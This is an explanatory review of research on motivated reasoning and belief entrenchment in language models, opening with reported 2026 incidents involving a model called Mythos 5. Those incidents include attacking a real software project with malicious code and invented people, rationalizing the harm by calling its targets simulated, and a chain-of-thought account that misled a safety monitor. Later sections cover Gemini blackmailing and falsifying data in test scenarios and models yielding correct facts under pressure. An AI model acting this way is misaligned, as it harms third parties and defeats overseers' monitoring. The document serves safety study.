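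The model's mistaken account of its situation would also have misled a monitor. Anthropic uses a language model to search records of its models' work for dangerous behavior. This monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in Mythos 5's run, because it accepted the chain of thought's account that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about 50% when the chain of thought was removed. The mistake was an entrenched error to the extent that it weakened a process that could have exposed it. Other safeguards did not depend on the model's explanations in the same way, and Anthropic reports that its new live monitors caught these behaviors reliably.

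Anthropic trained the models, designed the experiments and used language models to grade many of the results. It has released the record of the Mythos 5 run so that others can check its interpretation, and has given METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, wide access for a separate investigation. METR does not appear to have published that investigation by early November 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the speed of research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation of the incidents.

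### What the UK government's testers found

Another incident provides independent evidence. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Mythos 5, the model tried to attack a real software project. It submitted malicious code and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. This time the internet connection was deliberate, and according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. At that stage, AISI didn't know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

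AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

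The researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model also gave bad reasons for thinking that targets were simulated, but never for thinking that they were real. Ordinary confusion should produce some errors of both kinds, and AISI calls the pattern motivated reasoning.

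These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear statement stopped the original plan. The tasks and wording differed, which may be enough to explain the conflict. The statement's position may also matter, since Anthropic put it in the latest tool output, while AISI put its correction in a summary of earlier work. If a model's own later turns can override an instruction within three steps, a fact given as background may have little effect.

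### Prompt, momentum, indifference or rationalization?

The most charitable explanation is that the models relied on their instructions. People who build cybersecurity exercises deliberately make them realistic, so a realistic website is weak evidence against the prompt's claim that there is no internet. But many pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after reading the prompt Mythos 5 put the probability that it had reached the real internet at 1%, and that each new sign was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent signs, that probability should have risen to about 91%.

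The model could avoid this conclusion by supposing a simulation so complete that it would produce every one of the signs, but no evidence could count against that hypothesis. The model should then have estimated how likely it was that anyone had built such a simulation for one exercise. The prompt explains why Mythos 5 started with the wrong assumption, but not why it became more confident in that assumption as the evidence against it grew.

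Momentum explains more of that change. Each sentence the model writes about "the simulation" makes another like it more likely, even if the model has no wish to reach a particular conclusion. The effect of the scope reminder fits this explanation well. But when Anthropic gave several models, including Mythos 5, the record of the Mythos 5 run up to the point where it committed to its plan, they responded differently. Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay, the later model Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85%, and Mythos 5 declined in only about 23%. So the context alone did not produce the behavior, and something in Mythos 5's weights made it more likely to continue the plan already in the text.

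Mythos 5 cared at least somewhat whether its targets were real, because it changed course when a line of text stated that the machine was real. But it may have cared too little to check, and been willing to act while the answer was uncertain. It never ran a systematic test, although its plan required things that hardly belong in an exercise, such as a search for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Five times, it responded to signs of a real internet by remarking that its next step would work either way, though all five remarks concerned practical steps and none came while it was considering a harmful action. Anthropic calls a willingness to act under such uncertainty recklessness, and treats it as a separate fault from biased reasoning. Even an unbiased estimate of a 10% chance of harming strangers would have been a reason to stop.

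Rationalization would mean that the model's drive to finish the task shaped how it read the evidence. The one-sided mistakes that AISI found support this, as does Mythos 5 falling back on certainty when asked why it was carrying on. It also admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. Kunda argued that people who reason toward a conclusion they want usually need enough support to make it look reasonable. Similarly, ambiguous certificates left Mythos 5 room for an excuse, which the explicit statement removed.

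There is only weak evidence about whether the model privately knew its environment was real. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real, but the tool's translations can contain made-up details. They also sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing, but this may only have accurately described the text it was writing. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

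A bias toward finishing the task, strengthened by the model's own earlier text, explains more of these results than the prompt or indifference does. Researchers could more easily separate this bias from the effect of that earlier text if they assigned the motive at random and kept the evidence the same, as Babcock and colleagues did with the accident lawsuit. Anthropic's offer to let the research model quit without penalty comes close, but the company measured whether the model quit and did not report whether it also read the evidence more accurately.

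### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for the origin of the bias in its training records and did not find a single cause. A program searched reinforcement learning episodes and found milder versions of the bias in roughly 2 to 4% of them. In the most common version, a model argued that a violation was harmless because the tests would not detect it. If training had been rewarding such reasoning, it should have become more frequent, but the rate stayed flat in some models and fell in others. For Mythos 5, it fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% at the end. This is evidence against a direct reward, but the search could find only reasoning that the models wrote down.

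Reasoning like that in the incident was much rarer. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks that a fault had made impossible to complete as intended. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. It was right, since the websites in these tasks were imitations.

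Anthropic suggests that models, when unsure, may tend to think they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in simulations. The invented model trained almost entirely on practice servers made the same kind of mistake.

Anthropic then built an evaluation that it kept out of training, with 12 invented situations designed to elicit biased reasoning. It ran each situation five times per model, and another model graded the results from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased. Most of Anthropic's older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, even though it had behaved worst in the company's re-creation of the incidents. The later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. The researchers had chosen situations that brought out the bias in Mythos 5 and other existing models, which may make the newest models look somewhat better by comparison.

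Alignment training that gives models practice at respecting limits seems to have helped. In a typical exercise, developers make a task impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only if it accepts failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early exercises of this kind and one without. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake.

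To test their effect, the company took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training, which scored 5.2 on the evaluation, and continued training it with a wider set of these exercises. The score fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The exercises may not explain the whole difference, because the released version's training also penalized unnecessary questions, and a model that has learned not to ask questions may miss a chance to find out that it is wrong. The laboratory experiments that deliberately try to create rationalization are a better test of how training can produce it.

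In a re-creation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake, and it was partly right, because all of the runs were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of training or because they are better at noticing a test. If they behaved well because they noticed the test, the results would be weaker evidence of what they would do on real systems.

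### Suspecting a test can make behavior worse

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini sometimes behaves worse than usual when it suspects a test, whereas researchers have generally worried that models will behave better. The team used three sets of invented situations, which tempted Gemini to falsify records, to cheat at guessing a secret number, and to blackmail an executive who was about to delete it. A second language model read Gemini's full reasoning, judged whether Gemini thought the situation was contrived, and classified what Gemini took the situation to be.

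Gemini behaved unethically less often than its average when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it took the situation for a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. In the blackmail case, it sometimes reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's intended solution. Occasionally it recognized an ethics test but falsified the data anyway, and expressed delight at what it called "an incredibly clever puzzle".

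The researchers don't claim that these interpretations caused the behavior. Situations that look like puzzles may also make cheating easy, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers doubt that Gemini was making excuses, because most such tests score only a model's actions, not its reasons, so an excuse would gain it nothing. This is a good argument against calculated deception but a weaker one against motivated reasoning, which needs no plan. A habit of excusing shortcuts could persist from training in which shortcuts were rewarded.

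Models also seem to be acting more often on suspicions that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's auditors linked an internal sign of test awareness to a substantive choice in 43% of audit records for the company's newest model, Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made behavior better or worse, and the findings on Gemini suggest it could do either.

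Evaluators disagree about what to conclude when a model misbehaves in a setting it thinks is fake. Google DeepMind's team advises caution before calling such a model misaligned, since people also do things in games that they would never do in real life. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the misbehavior as important evidence even when the model has written that the setting is fake. The comparison with games holds only if the model can reliably tell when a setting is real, and in the 2026 incidents Mythos 5 either could not tell or did not try to.

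## Can training give a model something like a motive to reach a conclusion?

A language model rewarded in training for reaching one conclusion may keep arguing for it even when its instructions point to the opposite one. Researchers have produced this effect on purpose in small models. Whether it amounts to a motive depends partly on what happens inside the model before it starts to write, which several groups have tried to measure.

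### How reward could do the work of desire

On Kunda's account, a wish biases a person's reasoning. Reinforcement learning can bias a model's reasoning in much the same way, even if the model doesn't want anything. If a program scores only the final answer, training makes everything the model wrote before a high-scoring answer more likely, including any bad arguments.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model judges whether new products are ready to sell, and the scorer gives full marks for every yes, whatever the reasoning. At first, the model weighs the evidence evenly in 90% of its attempts, and 20% of these end in a yes. In the other 10%, it looks only for reasons to sell, and 80% of these end in a yes. One-sided attempts therefore make up 31% of the rewarded ones. If, after each round of training, the model reasons one-sidedly as often as it did in that round's rewarded attempts,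 the share of one-sided attempts rises from 10% to 31%, then 64%, then 88%.

If the scorer checked whether the products were actually ready, and careful reasoning got this right more often, the same procedure would favor careful reasoning. The danger arises when false answers can score higher than true ones.

A preliminary study, *Do models say what they learn?*, created such a gap deliberately. The researchers had a small chat model, Qwen 2.5 7B, recommend whether to approve $5,000 loans, and rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. It soon did so in about 99.5% of new cases, but it never gave nationality as a reason. One 65-year-old applicant spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model called this a minor concern when he was listed as Canadian and a sign of financial strain when he was listed as American.

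The researchers had expected the model to state its new rule, since nothing in training penalized that. They suggest that reward can't strengthen reasoning that never appears. When they rewarded decisions based on other attributes, such as age or education, the model became somewhat more likely to cite the attribute if answers citing it had already tended to match the rewarded ones before training.

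### Is human motivated reasoning a side effect of reward?

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that people's motivated reasoning may have a similar origin. He imagines a traveler who visits lion country and gets mauled. The traveler learns not to make such trips, because the brain weakens plans that turn out worse than expected. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant. If unpleasantness weakened perception in the same way, people would learn not to see lions, and lions would eat them. Alexander concludes that reward trains the parts of the brain that choose actions but has little effect on the parts that perceive.

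Some tasks involve both an action and a perception. People have to open a budgeting program to find out whether they are behind on their taxes, and bad news punishes them for opening it. They may learn not to check, but they would not learn to misread the screen, however bad the news. Politics involves many similar choices, such as which sources to consult and whether to accept an excuse. Alexander speculates that people make these choices partly with brain circuits that reward can train.

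Readers objected that reward should favor seeing the lion, because being eaten is much worse than being frightened. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander replies with an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but dies before selling any. Green arrows please him, red ones hurt, and nothing later punishes him for misreading them, yet he never starts to see red arrows as green. Alexander concedes that reward might still train vision as a whole, if misreading one arrow would require changes that also damaged the rest of the investor's sight. Another reader thought that people who avoid letters from the tax office learn normally but dislike opening the letters more than they value the contents.

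Alexander's proposal predicts that wishes bias where people look and which excuses they accept much more than what they see when they look. If people misperceived bad news as readily as they avoided it, that would count against the proposal. One reader, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, suggested pairing certain emoji with a shock, a sweet drink or a neutral sound, and expected people to notice the emoji for shocks as reliably as the ones for drinks. Alexander's proposal also predicts that result, so the experiment wouldn't distinguish between his account and the reader's. A stronger test would reward randomly chosen people for leaving bad news unread, then check whether they became more biased about unrelated subjects.

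Bias can also appear quickly. In the bargaining experiment on an accident lawsuit, people favored their randomly assigned side within a single session. If Alexander is right, they must already have had a general habit learned from earlier rewards.

Language models have no obvious counterpart to the protection he describes for human vision. The same weights process the evidence and produce the answer, and reinforcement learning can change any of them. His mechanism may therefore describe models better than it describes people.

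### Arguing around written principles

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) tested what a model does when its instructions conflict with what training rewarded. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, in five runs. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with its reasoning. The scores were based on the behavior, not the quality of the reasoning. Over ten rounds, training made responses like the highest-scoring one more likely and responses like the lowest-scoring one less likely.

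Howe and Carroll then gave the models new questions, along with principles that were not used in training and called for the opposite behavior.

| Behavior that training rewarded | What the principles asked for |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Avoiding harm |
| Choosing a certain, middling outcome | The highest possible payoff, whatever the risk |
| Choosing a gamble | Security and low risk |
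| Taking a smaller benefit now | Long-term value |
| Waiting for a larger benefit | Quick, tangible results |

As training went on, all five models increasingly disregarded the principles and found reasons why their choices were acceptable. One question offered a choice between a path with a good chance of hidden treasure and a path with a guaranteed supply of small tools. The model trained to play safe chose the tools and claimed that the principle of maximizing payoff supported this, because the highest potential reward was "the certainty of finding unique mindfulness tools". The model trained to gamble twisted the opposite principles to justify choosing the treasure.

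In the four tasks about choices, the test prompt encouraged this by instructing the model to state its preference first and then explain how each principle supported it. But the prompt stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain why the reasoning got worse with training. Howe and Carroll also tried a prompt that simply instructed the model to apply the principles rigorously. With that prompt, the models followed the principles more often, but in most settings they still followed them less as training continued.

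To measure motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll had another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read the principles, the question and the reasoning, then score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Average scores rose in all five settings, from mostly genuine to highly motivated. The grader's instructions listed ignoring the principles as a sign that reasoning wasn't genuine, so part of the rise may only show that the model being graded ignored them.

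The harmful requests are clearer evidence because the prompt did not ask for a preference first. After one round of training, the model's reasoning identified a question about buying illegal drugs as harmful. After four rounds, its reasoning stated that the request didn't explicitly promote harm to any individual or group, and included a plan to answer it.

The grader had trouble telling genuine reasoning from motivated reasoning. After one round of training in the safe-choice run, it rated about 45% of responses as mostly genuine or better, although the model had followed the principles in almost 60%. With an earlier version of its instructions, the grader missed about 20% of the motivated reasoning, and Howe and Carroll needed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro to find those cases.

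In a few cases, the model's reasoning led the grader to mark a wrong answer correct. Under a principle that favored long-term value, one model recommended an ordinary sword now over a legendary one in a year, because the buyer might no longer need a sword by then. The grader called this a reasonable interpretation and marked the answer correct. When given only the answer in such cases, the grader correctly marked it wrong. The monitor that read Mythos 5's explanations in 2026 was also more accurate without them.

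Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading company would train a model entirely on data that conflict with its principles, and they don't know what would happen if only 5% of the data did. Anthropic searched its training records and found no rise in such reasoning, so reward may not have caused the 2026 incidents in this way. Howe and Carroll also gave the model all the relevant facts with each question, so their experiment couldn't test whether reward teaches a model to avoid looking for unwelcome ones.

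### Hints the reasoning doesn't mention

Researchers can also put a conclusion in the prompt and see whether the model argues for it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already written in the model's name, or a label in the question's data that marked one option as correct. They called the reasoning motivated if the model chose the hinted option only when given the hint.

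This is a loose use of the term, because nobody rewarded the models for agreeing with these hints, and following an expert can be sensible. But the models often justified the hinted option as if they had reached it without help. The most effective hint was the answer in the model's own name, and the least effective was the label. Hints had the least effect on algebra questions and the most on common-sense questions, where it is presumably easier to make a case for several options.

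Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes, statistical programs that predict something about a model from its internal activity. They kept only the responses whose text didn't appear to mention the expert or the label. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen motivated response above a randomly chosen response of another kind, so guessing would score 50%. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes scored between 65% and 82%.

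A harder task is to tell whether a model that chose the hinted option would have chosen it without the hint. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did by reading the finished text. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly for Llama. A larger model might have found more in the text.

Another probe predicted which option the hint had named. For Qwen, on one set of four-option questions, it was right 99% of the time near the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell midway through to close to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. The model may have returned to the hint as it settled on an answer. But probes could also detect hints that models had rejected, so detecting a hint doesn't show that it influenced the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the patterns their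 probes used cause the behavior.

### How often models rationalize without a hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization without planting anything in the prompt. They asked models 4,834 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair compared the same two things, but the second reversed their order, so a model that answered no to both contradicted itself.

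Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, correctly answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because they lie in different hemispheres. When the researchers asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if the model was much less accurate on one version than on the other and its errors matched a general lean toward yes or no on that type of question. The table gives the share of pairs that met this standard.

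| Model | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short limit on extended reasoning | 0.04% |

Models that reason at length before answering generally did better, but more reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse when given room for much longer reasoning, because it sometimes made up reasons to answer yes or no to questions it had previously declined to answer.

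Some contradictions may have an innocent cause, since a change in wording can lead a model to recall different facts. This might explain about half of the typical model's contradictory pairs, in which only the facts changed. It can't explain another 18%, in which the model kept the facts but changed the argument.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published comparable rates for the leading models of 2026. *DERELAB* (2026) gives some evidence about newer open models, including several versions of Gemma 4. It asked six models whether a conclusion still held after an update and whether the update weakened the case for it. Most did worse on the second question when it was asked first. *DERELAB* concludes that, in the original order, they had partly been fitting their description of the evidence to the answer they had just given.

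### What could "motive" mean here?

Calling this a motive could mean that the model represents its conclusion first and then argues toward it. But the written reasoning might instead be a by-product that doesn't affect the answer, or the model might be imitating human rationalizations from its training text. The table lists a test for each explanation.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
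|---|---|---|
| Conclusion first | Read the answer from internal activity before the reasoning, then alter that activity | The answer changes, and the model finds arguments for the new one |
| By-product | Remove or replace the reasoning | The answer stays the same |
| Imitation | Compare models with and without reward-based training, or with different training text | Rationalization appears without reward and depends on the text |

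Imitation could be true alongside either of the other two explanations, because it would account for where the habit came from, while they describe what happens during a single response.

On some tasks, the conclusion does seem to come before the written reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on yes-or-no questions. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes predicted their answers with scores above 90% on most tasks, but 69% to 88% on logic problems. The researchers then pushed the models' internal activity toward the opposite answer. One model, pushed to accept an implausible sentence about sports, wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases, a model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Equally strong pushes in unrelated directions changed fewer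 answers.

The push continued while the models wrote their final answers, so it may have affected those answers directly. When Cox and colleagues tried the method on one model trained to reason at length, they could partly predict its answers but had little success changing them. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with reasoning models deciding whether to use a tool. Altering the models' internal activity reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the reversal.

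When a model settles on an answer depends on the task and the training. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues found that two large models often settled early on questions that only required recall, but did genuine reasoning on hard science questions. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that when models decided whether to refuse a request, later reasoning rarely changed the decision indicated by the opening words. In *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, a model trained to reason about whether to intervene or stay silent showed little sign of its decision until the end of its reasoning.

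The by-product explanation has mixed support. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted misleading reasoning, all five models changed more than half their answers on one task, even though reasoning had done little to improve their accuracy on it.

The loan experiment is stronger evidence that a model's written reasoning can affect its decision. When the researchers kept the reasoning but switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Nationality therefore affected the decision mostly by changing what the model wrote about the applicant, so correcting that text could change the decision.

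Reasoning can be honest even if the model settled on its answer early, since a person can know an answer and still explain it accurately. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which tested for early decisions by cutting the reasoning short, distinguished them from dishonest reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when the model's initial belief was strong, its answers tended to stay the same with or without reasoning. It also found that misleading reasoning was more common when that belief was weak.

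Imitation probably explains part of the habit. Arcuschin and colleagues found contradictions in 3.25% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, which had only learned to predict text, compared with 2.09% for a related model trained further as an assistant. So models can rationalize without reinforcement learning. But imitation doesn't explain why Howe and Carroll got opposite excuses from the same starting model when they rewarded opposite choices. The model may have learned how to make excuses from human writing, while reward determined which choices it defended.

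Developers can also add rationalizations to the training text. If they have good answers but no record of the reasoning behind them, they can give a model each answer and ask it to write reasoning that leads there. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tries to make this practice safer. Comparing a model trained on such text with an otherwise identical model trained on reasoning written before the answer would show how much the text contributes to the habit of rationalizing.

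## Do language models cling to their beliefs or give them up too easily?

Language models do both, sometimes within one conversation. When they reason alone, most of the models researchers have tested tend to become more confident in their initial positions. When a user keeps disagreeing, many give up correct answers, including that the Earth is round. The results seem contradictory partly because the experiments put different kinds of pressure on the models.

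### Predicting a change of mind

By the rule Dorst described, a rational reasoner cannot predict which way its next update will go. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 70% but expects to say 80% after thinking it over should say 80% now. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule into a test that needs no answer key. A model reasons about a yes-or-no question step by step. A second model, usually GPT-4o, reads the reasoning and estimates after each step how likely a yes is, from 0 to 1. The researchers do this for more than a hundred questions and fit a straight line to the results:

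change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. It should be about zero for a rational reasoner, and it is positive if high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. Here are two questions with invented numbers:

- Belief starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.15, a change of −0.05.
- Belief starts at 0.8 and ends at 0.85, a change of +0.05.

The changes differ by 0.10 and the starting beliefs by 0.60, so M is about 0.17. Two questions are too few to prove anything, because good arguments may have justified both changes, but the same pattern over a hundred questions would be suspicious.

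He and colleagues used forecasting questions, decisions about which papers a conference should accept, and opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. The table gives the scores for models that reasoned alone with no special instructions. Each score is for a single step of reasoning, so the bias can build up over a long answer.

| Model | Forecasting | Opinions | Paper review |
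|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Only GPT-4o's forecasting score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across the instructions the researchers tried, 51 of 54 scores for models reasoning alone were positive. DeepSeek R1, which its developers trained to reason at length, was the least biased overall. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides, none of the forecasting scores differed significantly from zero, but many of the paper review scores did.

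In forecasting, higher scores were associated with worse predictions. A model with a score of about 0.04 typically did worse than it would have by answering 50% every time. He et al. call this bias toward a model's first opinion "belief entrenchment". It is a weaker condition than an entrenched error, because a model can have the bias without disabling anything that would correct it.

One weakness of the test is that the second model estimates how likely the answer looks to an outside reader. If a model has already settled on an answer but reveals it gradually, the estimates will rise even though its answer hasn't changed. Other judges, including two people who rated a small sample, largely agreed with GPT-4o's estimates, but they would have read the same gradual disclosure, so their agreement doesn't rule out this problem.

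The bias may also fade. *From Drift to Coherence* had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Their probabilities drifted at first, which breaks the martingale rule, but then settled. A settled belief can still be wrong, and the models received no new outside evidence during either experiment.

### Looking for evidence and accepting it

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested eleven models on a rule-discovery task that psychologists designed for people. In the classic version, the experimenter says that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule, and participants propose other triples to work out the rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" may try 8, 10, 12. That fits both the guess and the real rule, which is any three rising numbers. Only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the guess is wrong. Like people, the models often proposed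 triples that fitted their guess.

Prompting the models to think of counterexamples reduced the bias. This remedy comes from research on people and resembles telling them to consider the opposite. A vaguer instruction seems to do little. When He and colleagues told models to remember they might be wrong, the average score was 0.072, compared with 0.075 without the instruction. Telling people to be fair and unbiased had also failed to help.

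*DERELAB* tests whether models accept contrary evidence once they have it. Its problems use made-up words so models can't rely on remembered facts. For example, a model might read that kitylus normally glow and that Deraw is a kitylu, and conclude that Deraw glows. It then reads that Deraw is an exception. For cases in which a model had answered yes, the researchers compared its accuracy after supporting updates with its accuracy after contrary ones. The table gives the difference in percentage points for some models.

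| Model | Rules with exceptions | Categories within categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3 32B with extended reasoning | 1 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |

The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type, though in one of the 17 it was negligible in size. On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5% of the contrary updates. Extended reasoning almost removed the bias from Qwen3 32B, but GPT-5 mini, which also reasons before it answers, had a gap of 67 points on the same problems.

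Some models identified contrary evidence but didn't revise their answers accordingly. GPT-5 mini correctly labeled a contrary update as weakening the conclusion in 95% of cases, but gave the right new answer in only 20%. It may have treated a weakened conclusion as still probably true, although under the problem's rules the update overturned it.

A bias toward answering yes could also explain these gaps. The comparison includes only cases in which the model had said yes, so a model with this bias would do well after supporting updates and badly after contrary ones. To distinguish this bias from clinging, the researchers would also need cases in which a model had said no and then received evidence for yes. The gaps also depend on the format. One version of Gemma 4 had no gap on rules with exceptions, but it had a gap of 26 points when the researchers swapped the order of two questions.

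### Debates in which both sides expect to win

Opposition can make models more confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged three-round debates on policy questions among ten models. Each model privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its speeches. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to about 100%.

| Debate | After the opening | After the final speech |
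|---|---|---|
| Against a different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Against an identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Against a copy, told the odds are exactly even | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. The debates between copies of the same model are the clearest evidence of bias, because neither copy could have been the better debater and each was told in its prompt that its opponent was equally capable.

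Each model estimated its chance of winning after writing its own speech but before reading its opponent's speech from the same round, so it had its own best points in context but not the reply to them. A careful debater would allow for an equally good speech from the other side. The models' growing confidence that they would win also doesn't show that they became surer of the policy they were defending.

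### Giving way without evidence

In other experiments, models give up correct answers quickly. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions, then sent up to four messages that promoted the wrong answer by repeating it, arguing for it, citing supposed authorities or appealing to emotion. After each message, the researchers asked the original question again separately, so a polite concession in the model's reply didn't itself count as a change. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the messages did not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

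| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Is this post hateful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84 | 43 | 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58 | 29 | 61 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61 | 17 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 13 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 5 | 46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 2 | 5 |

In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, 82.5% of the changes came after the first message. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, since Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model yielded more often overall than the version a tenth of its size.

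None of these were leading models even when the experiment took place. All the messages argued for wrong answers, so a model that ignored every message would have scored 100%. The same problem affects the results of the remedy Huang and colleagues tried, training models on examples of their own failures. This training raised GPT-4o mini's resistance from 60% to nearly 99%, but nobody tested whether the model would still accept a true correction. Llama 3.3 70B's resistance stayed below 14%.

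In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk language models out of beliefs that a person would hardly consider giving up, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round. Over 20 turns, they appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a model can't really know anything because it has only learned patterns from text, but they offered no evidence against the beliefs. When they asked DeepSeek Reasoner to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data, it agreed and said that the Earth is flat.

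Sokol and colleagues tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. Every model gave way at some point. Some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship but eventually yielded to the philosophical arguments. They first conceded that their confidence only reflected their training text, then treated that concession as a reason to withdraw the fact. A person who can't answer a skeptic would more likely go on believing that the Earth is round, though the study did not put people through the same conversation.

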